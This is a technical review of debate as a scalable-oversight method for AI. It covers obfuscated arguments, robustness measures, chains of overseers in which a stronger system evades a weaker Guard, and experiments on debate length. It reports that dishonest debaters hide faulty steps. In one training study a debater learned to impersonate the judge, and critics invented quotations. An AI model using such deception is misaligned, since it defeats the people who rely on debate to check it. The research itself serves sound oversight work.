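The debate about the program works because the second system knows where the error is. But according to *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know to be wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

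Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. One factor must be smaller than the number's square root. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. She is right about nine of them, but Bob doesn't know which one she is wrong about. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten again. They need about 308 splits to reach a single number, and Bob has one chance in ten of picking the right range each time.

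Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. But they found they could build similar arguments for all the physics puzzles in their experiments with human debaters. They also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. With slightly more careful choices, she can keep splitting both claims so that the argument still contains only one error. After ten levels of splitting, there are 1,024 final claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

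Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In one pair of honest arguments about the physics puzzles, each had about 30 claims before the debaters had worked out half of it. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between near certainty and a probability of 96%. A judge who checks a few claims would probably find nothing wrong in either an honest or a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose an error. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong.

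### Writing out the whole argument

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up recursion. They use cross-examination, so Alice has to write out every step of her argument. Each step is simple enough for Bob to check, so she can't hide an error.

The drawback is that the argument becomes long, because whoever writes the software change would have to justify every piece of code in advance against every plausible objection. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can follow may be far too long for an AI system to write, even if the system's own reasoning was short.

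Fragile arguments also require more human answers if people's answers vary. If a shift of one percentage point in those answers can change the probability of the final result by up to K percentage points, the number of answers the protocol needs is proportional to K². The 20 million answers needed for K = 1 become two billion for K = 10. In an argument with T steps, the protocol saves human judgment only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

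### Betting on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the recursion but has Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true instead of finding the error. Alice then picks one sub-claim for the debate to continue on and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too low or too high. A person judges the last claim. Alice gains the size of the error in Bob's estimate if she named the right direction and loses that amount otherwise.

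In a debate with a single split into the ten ranges, Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten she is right and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. To gain on average, she would need to know something about the factor's position that Bob doesn't.

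In longer debates, Alice can also earn a reward at each level if Bob's new estimates don't fit his earlier one. The rewards grow with each level, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late still ends with a net gain.

An honest Alice can have trouble with a fragile argument. If a claim needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, Bob can give each a 93% chance. If the sub-claims are treated as independent, the chance that all ten are true is then only 48%, although no estimate is off by more than seven points. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if every sub-claim's probability is off by at most one point, the conclusion's is off by at most ρ points. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

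Stability matters only when Alice is honest. Bob can still defeat an unstable false argument, so instability makes the protocol reject some correct arguments but doesn't make it less safe. The guarantee, however, applies only to the average over many questions, and Bob must adapt his strategy to Alice's, so he needs several training updates for each of hers. The bound on his computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion when q is ten, so each split must produce only a few sub-claims.

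### How many sub-claims have to be wrong

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol has a guarantee for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol relies on a measure of how fragile an argument is.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and she names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob can pick one at random, without reading any of them, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false sub-claim. If Alice had named only 50 papers, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and his chance might be as low as 1 in 50.

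*Fractional block sensitivity* (ρ) extends this idea to any way of combining sub-claims. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a nonnegative weight tᵢ so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get 0, so ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9. For a two-thirds majority, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

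| Rule for 99 sub-claims | Alice says are true | Errors needed to overturn the claim | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one must be true | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All must be true (AND) | 99 | 1 | 99 |

Under the corrected definition of stability in prover-estimator debate, an argument is stable for a given ρ exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

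### A debate with a limit on fragility

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the depth d, a limit ρ, and a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote. Alice states her answer to the main question. Each level then has the same steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers, combined by the rule, don't give the answer she is defending.
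2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of her split. If it exceeds the limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights tᵢ, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

After d levels, a person judges the claim they have reached. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

If Alice's main answer is false, this catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Correcting all her false answers to the first-level sub-claims would flip her main answer to the true one, so those sub-claims form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, while the weights of all the first-level sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one she answered falsely with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, she is still defending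 a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and in that case the person judging the final claim will disagree with her.

Bob doesn't need to know which answer is false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the error from him. But in the example with the ten ranges, a single error overturns the claim and ρ is 10. Under a limit of 4, Alice would lose on the first split.

A single debate doesn't reliably expose a lie. For ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of exposing one is guaranteed to be at least 1 in 64, and raising that guarantee to 99% takes 293 debates. Bob makes his random choices independently in each debate, so they can all run at the same time without adding rounds, but they require 293 human judgments.

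An honest Alice always wins if she knows a suitable way to split each claim and can answer every sub-claim she names. With 22 sub-claims per split and three levels, she answers 66 sub-claims in each debate instead of writing out the full argument, which has 10,648 final claims.

### Why more rounds can't save judgments

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a *black box*, meaning that we can learn about it only by asking. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the entire tree of claims and may talk to Alice for any number of rounds. The checker may ask m questions, including any that Bob answers himself by predicting what people would say.

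1. Start with a case where Alice is right. The checker asks about each final claim with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree, treated as one large split. Then there is a sensitive block of final claims that the checker asks about with probability at most m/R. For example, if 10,000 claims must all be true and the checker asks 100 questions, there is some claim that it asks about at most 1% of the time.
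3. Suppose people's answers were different for exactly the claims in that block. Alice's main claim would then be false, but the checker would notice a difference only by asking about the block.
4. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then R is at least ρ^d. To find a block that the checker rarely asks about, choose such a block of sub-claims at the top, then another inside each of those sub-claims, and so on down the tree.

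A checker that is right at least two-thirds of the time in both cases therefore needs at least ρ^d/3 questions. More rounds don't change this number, because the checker could already talk to Alice for any number of rounds.

The bound assumes that the final claims are all different questions, because one answer would settle them all if they were the same. The bound also holds for doubly-efficient debate. Although the judge asks about only one step, Bob first has to check all the steps himself, and the bound counts his checks too.

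A protocol could do better if it could use the inner workings of human judgment, as some classical proof systems do with ordinary programs. Li and colleagues consider this implausible because the protocol would have to "read the code" behind people's decisions.

### Fewer, wider levels

Suppose Alice's full argument has about 10,000 final claims. She can reach them through one wide split or several narrower ones. The table compares ρ^d, the order of magnitude of the number of human judgments needed, for two kinds of argument.

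| Levels (d) | Sub-claims per split (q) | Final claims (q^d) | ρ^d if all must be true | ρ^d for two-thirds majorities | Sub-claims Alice answers in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16 | 200 |
| 3 | 22 | 10,648 | 10,648 | 64 | 66 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 256 | 40 |

If every sub-claim must be true, ρ equals q, so ρ^d equals the number of final claims at any depth, and recursion saves no judgments. The same happens when debaters check a computation by repeatedly dividing it in half. Both halves must be correct, so ρ is 2. A computation of a million steps has about 20 levels, so ρ^d is about 2²⁰, which is roughly the number of steps.

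With two-thirds majorities, each level multiplies the number of judgments by about 4. If q is odd and Alice says that exactly two-thirds of the sub-claims are true, ρ is exactly 4q/(q + 3), so narrow splits need slightly fewer judgments than the table shows. For 21 sub-claims and three levels, ρ^d is about 43. Wider splits with fewer levels still need fewer judgments.

In the auction, bidders use each round to learn something they need for the next, whereas each level of recursive debate is another chance for Bob to pick a true sub-claim and lose track of the lie. But using fewer levels means splitting claims more widely, which can make more work for Alice. If she started afresh in each of the ρ^d debates, she would answer 40,000 sub-claims in total with one level, 3,200 with two, 4,224 with three and 10,240 with four.

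Alice can't get the benefit of a wide split just by rewriting an argument with several levels as a single list. Suppose she divides 9,801 papers into 99 fields of 99 papers each. She says 66 fields support her conclusion, each by 66 papers to 33. To overturn it, 17 of those fields would have to change sides, which would take 17 errors in each, or 289 in total. A single vote among all 9,801 papers with the same two-thirds support would take 1,634 errors to overturn. But the single vote is a different argument, and may be a worse one if it lets a few large fields outweigh all the others.

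Mathematical proofs usually need every step to be correct, while scientific conclusions often rest on many pieces of evidence, some of which can be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

### Replacing Bob with random checks

An overseer may not need a second debater when arguments are robust. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether debate can rely on two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth. It instead has a single AI system prove to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly, including any steps that depend on human judgment.

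This can't work for every computation. If the result depends on many human answers all being right, the judge has to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore require either that the computation be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, or that a low-degree polynomial can describe the source of the answers. The second condition suits a database encoded as such a polynomial better than it suits human judgment.

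In the next table, D is the depth of the circuit that describes the computation. The figures leave out constants and smaller factors.

| Condition | Rounds | Questions the judge asks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | D | 1/ε |
| Robust, with questions in s stages that depend on earlier answers | s × D | s/ε |
| Robust, and the AI can't break the cryptography | Constant | 1/ε |
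| Low-degree source, and the AI can't break the cryptography | Polylogarithmic | 1 |

In the constant-round version, the AI lists all the questions and answers it used and sends the judge a short cryptographic code that commits it to this list. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers. The judge picks random entries from the list and checks the answers with people. If ε is 1%, a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, so 459 random checks find at least one wrong answer with more than 99% probability.

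In the papers example, Bob does somewhat better than random checks. If Alice says that two-thirds of a large number of papers support her, about one-sixth of her answers must be wrong to overturn the majority, so a random check finds an error about one time in six. Bob finds one about one time in four, because he ignores the papers that Alice says don't support her. Debate is also more flexible, because Alice can work out her argument one branch at a time, while the single AI needs a complete circuit for the computation at the start.

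### Chains of overseers

Levels can also be successive AI systems, each overseeing a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ask how many steps such a chain should have. In their model, a trusted system called the Guard oversees a stronger one called Houdini, which tries to evade it. If the Guard succeeds, Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next step.

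Both have Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. With a Guard rated G and a Houdini rated H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. A longer chain has more steps that can fail, but the gap at each step is smaller.

Suppose the final Houdini is 1,200 points stronger than the first Guard in general ability, and every additional point of general ability adds one point to a system's rating in either role. Suppose also that the task favours the Guard by 800 points when both are equally able. The formula gives:

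| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 20 | 76% |

Seven steps are best in this example. Engels and colleagues prove that if the task strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches the gap in general ability multiplied by ln(10)/400, which gives 6.9 here. If the task favours neither side, one step is best, but its chance of success is only 0.1%.

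Engels and colleagues also estimated ratings from four games between language models and used them to predict the best chain's success rate with a gap of 400 points in general ability. They predicted 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. They tested only single steps of oversight, and their predictions for longer chains assume that errors at different steps are independent.

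## What experiments find when debates get longer or shorter

In most experiments that compare debates of different lengths, the first criticism of an answer helps the judge more than anything that follows. Later rounds have helped more when researchers selected or trained debaters to persuade a weak judge.

### A critique with and without rebuttals

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared short and long debates about code, logic and maths problems, extending their earlier results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the short version, one AI model proposes a solution, and a second copy of it reads the solution and writes a critique that may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the long version, the two copies also write rebuttals before the verdict, simultaneously in each round. The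 code and logic experiments had two rounds of rebuttals.

The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 60.8% of the time but scores 0.378.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems | Solution alone | With critique | With critique and rebuttals |
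|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 119 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
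| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 975 | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 988 | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The critique raised the scores of Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-35B by 0.07 to 0.19. Rebuttals then changed those scores by at most 0.02. The largest effect of rebuttals in the table was a 0.05 drop for the smallest judge on maths. In the code and logic experiments where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases.

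Extra speeches did more harm when there was no critic. On the maths problems, Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 0.641 to 0.535 when the proposer kept defending its own solution, and the other two judges also got worse.

Rebuttals may have had little effect because the judges mostly followed the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it got right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping, although the problems that mislead a critic are probably also harder to judge. Their earlier review of transcripts seems to suggest the opposite, since in the pairings where debate helped, the judges checked the solution themselves in most of their correct verdicts. But the published checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges do when a critic misleads them.

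A commenter objected that this is closer to a grader with an assistant than to an adversarial debate, because the critic may agree, which leaves nothing to rebut.

### Choosing the solutions that win

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied what happens when debaters get better at winning. The main experiment used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in some, but at most 60%, of trial attempts. The questions came from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs in Lean (miniF2F). For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The debaters spoke in turn, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

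The researchers then simulated a debater that drafts several solutions and submits the one most likely to win. This method, called *best-of-n* selection, substitutes for training and takes less compute. The more solutions the debater drafts, the more it adapts to the judge's preferences and mistakes.

- **LiveCodeBench:** With no critic, choosing from more drafts produced solutions that the judge liked better but that were less often correct. This is over-fitting to the judge. A critique stopped it, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further.
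- **ARC-AGI-1:** Choosing from more drafts raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. A rebuttal brought a further gain.
- **Lean:** A critique reduced over-fitting, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

The pattern was similar with other debaters, including GPT-5.4-mini, and with other judges. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, debate also beat a proposer working alone with as many extra thinking tokens as the debate had used, but on Lean the extra thinking worked better. Selecting the most damaging critiques or the most persuasive rebuttals made no clear difference overall, so an ordinary critique and rebuttal provided most of the benefit.

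In one of the programming questions, the winning critique rightly rejected Sonnet's formula but got the arithmetic wrong. The formula was for the expected number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. Both critiques used the example of a star with two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6. One critique gave the true value as 6 and reported no error there, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The other gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one end, and each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average.

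### Training against a fixed judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters instead of selecting among their drafts. They used maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model wrote solutions as Alice and critiques as Bob. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

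Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critique in each debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. With an automatic answer checker used in training, it reached 77.3%.

In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal from Alice brought no further benefit. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, accuracy was highest with a critique and a rebuttal, lower with only a critique, and lowest with neither. Its accuracy with the rebuttal was almost the same as the normal judge's with a critique alone.

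The extra round made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics, but it didn't make the debaters more honest. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. In early runs with no word limit on critiques, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

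### How rebuttals can matter in one experiment and not another

Elasky and his co-authors measured verdicts on a fixed set of solutions, while Arcadia Alignment used the judge to choose among solutions. A few changed verdicts hardly affect the measurement by Elasky and his co-authors, but they can change which solution is chosen in Arcadia Alignment's setup.

Suppose a judge evaluates 50 solutions, each after a critique, and gets 47 (94%) right. The other three are wrong solutions that completely convince the judge, so a debater who submits the most convincing solution will submit one of them. If a rebuttal round exposes those three, only 6% of the judge's verdicts change, but the debater now submits a different solution.

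The critics also had different instructions. Arcadia Alignment told its critics never to concede, so they attacked correct solutions too, and a rebuttal let the proposer answer false accusations. In the experiments by Elasky and his co-authors, the critic could endorse a correct solution instead of attacking it.

Optimisation alone doesn't make a rebuttal useful, since Kenton and colleagues found no benefit with their normal judge. A weak judge isn't enough either, since Qwen3-4B, the weakest in the table above, did worse with rebuttals. A rebuttal seems most useful when the critique leaves errors that the judge can't detect alone but can recognise once the other side replies.

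### Counting up to five rounds

Few experiments with a judge go beyond two or three rounds. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tests debates of up to five rounds about whether an AI system's answer to a harmful request is unsafe. It uses Qwen3-14B as the judge and measures agreement with the benchmark's labels using κ, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Debate rounds | κ |
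|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

The first round accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain. The slight fall after the third round may be noise. In *MADRAG* (2026), where an advocate and a sceptic discuss a student's essay before a judge grades it, a second round made the grades much less accurate. The paper suggests this is because longer debates drift from the point and become contradictory.

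Gains also tend to level off in group discussions among models, which have no separate judge. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), models turn written descriptions of planning problems into mathematical ones. On one benchmark, their accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.3% in the first round, and later rounds added little. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a pilot with three models and 50 graduate-level science questions, in which most of the improvement came by the fourth round. By then, the share of questions on which all three models agreed had also stopped rising. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), extra rounds helped little, but increasing the group from two models to six raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 53.4% to 56.6%. These results are weak evidence about oversight, because a group can agree on a wrong answer.

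### People as judges

Kenton and colleagues report that in early experiments by Parrish and others in 2022, neither one nor two rounds of debate significantly improved people's answers to hard questions about long texts. Later experiments had better results, but they changed what the judge could see. In the set-up Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it.

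With this kind of hidden text, Michael and others found in 2023 that debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and others reported gains from debates between AI models in 2024. Kenton and others found more mixed results that year when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. These studies therefore differ mainly in the judge's access to evidence, and the contrast between them doesn't show that longer debates work better. In a preliminary test, Elasky and others found that letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect, and they note that Khan's team had found the same.

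Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar technologies for three rounds, writing at the same time. The share of people who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim, the share stayed close to 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

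All these debates were the same length, so one round might have worked just as well. But Carro and colleagues tested whether people benefit from more discussion among themselves. After the debate, groups of two to four judges talked for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, worked better. Group accuracy measured this way rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

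### More fact-checks in debates of the same length

Giving the judge more information can also backfire. In an experiment with 106 questions about three fictional worlds, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated for three exchanges, one arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of the worlds, but the judge could ask another model whether they supported a particular statement. The experiment varied the number of these fact-checks but not the number of rounds.

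| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. With 20 fact-checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

The larger judge got some debates right without fact-checks but wrong with them. About 60% of these went wrong because the fact-checker rejected a statement that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention a dispute, and the fact-checker answered no instead of "not addressed". The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's whole argument.

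In theory, debates in which the judge reads only a few bits avoid the second problem because the opponent chooses what the judge should check, but here the judge had to choose. The theory also assumes that every check returns the right answer, and the fact-checker didn't always return it.

### What experiments can show about worst-case bounds

Two-round debate can do well on a thousand programming problems without contradicting a lower bound on rounds, because those problems may not include the hard inputs. If debaters fail in an experiment, that doesn't prove a lower bound either, since better debaters might have succeeded with the same number of rounds.

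Most of the tasks in these experiments need only two rounds in theory. A critic can refute a wrong program by naming one input on which it fails, and a judge who can run the program needs no further argument. A language model that has to work out the output without running the program may still benefit from a rebuttal, as the random walk example suggests. The extra round then makes up for the judge's mistakes in checking, so its benefit doesn't show how many rounds the problem itself requires.

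Researchers could test whether debaters need more rounds for harder questions by using an archive of nested folders like the one behind Håstad's theorem. They could add levels while keeping messages short and letting the judge open only one document. With too few rounds, even perfect debaters would fail on some archives. The experiment would show how close trained debaters come to the best possible result when they have enough rounds.

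### A direct test of the auction comparison

None of these experiments varies both the number of rounds and how information is divided among the participants. An auction could test the two together. Suppose 1,000 bidders each want one item, and there are 1,000 items of four kinds:

| Number of items | Bidders who want each item |
|---|---|
| 100 | All 1,000 |
| 100 | About 100 |
| 100 | About 10 |
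| 700 | One, a different bidder for each item |

Nobody knows in advance which items are popular. The best allocation serves about 99% of the bidders. Researchers would run debates or auctions of one to five rounds under three conditions:

1. **Private lists:** Each of 1,000 AI agents sees one bidder's list. All agents write at once, and each may name one item per round.
2. **Split information:** Two debaters each see 500 lists and speak in turn.
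3. **Full information:** Two debaters each see all 1,000 lists and speak in turn.

Naming an item takes 10 bits, so the agents can together write 10,000 bits per round. Each debater would get the same 10,000 bits per turn, enough for a complete allocation. In every condition, the same weaker model would act as judge, look up at most ten lists and announce an allocation. The experiment would count how many bidders receive an item they want. The number of lookups must stay fixed, or a change in the result could come from extra checking instead of extra rounds.

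For the private lists, the baseline is the algorithm that names random items. By a rough calculation, it serves about 170 bidders after one round, 400 after two, 770 after three and 800 after four, with no improvement in the fifth.

Two debaters with split information could do much better if they cooperated. The first could serve nearly all of their own 500 bidders, and the second could then serve at least about 350 more, because that many have an item nobody else wants. But if they compete, neither can expose the other's false claims about the unseen lists. If a debater invents 50 of 500 matches, ten random lookups would catch at least one only about 65% of the time.

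If rounds are necessary because information is divided, the agents with private lists should improve steeply over the first three rounds, while the fully informed debaters should improve little after the second. If the fully informed debaters also kept improving through the fifth round, the cause would have to be something else, such as mistakes in their search or a judge who needs several explanations. To test how the number of rounds grows with market size, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with, for example, 100 and 10,000 bidders.
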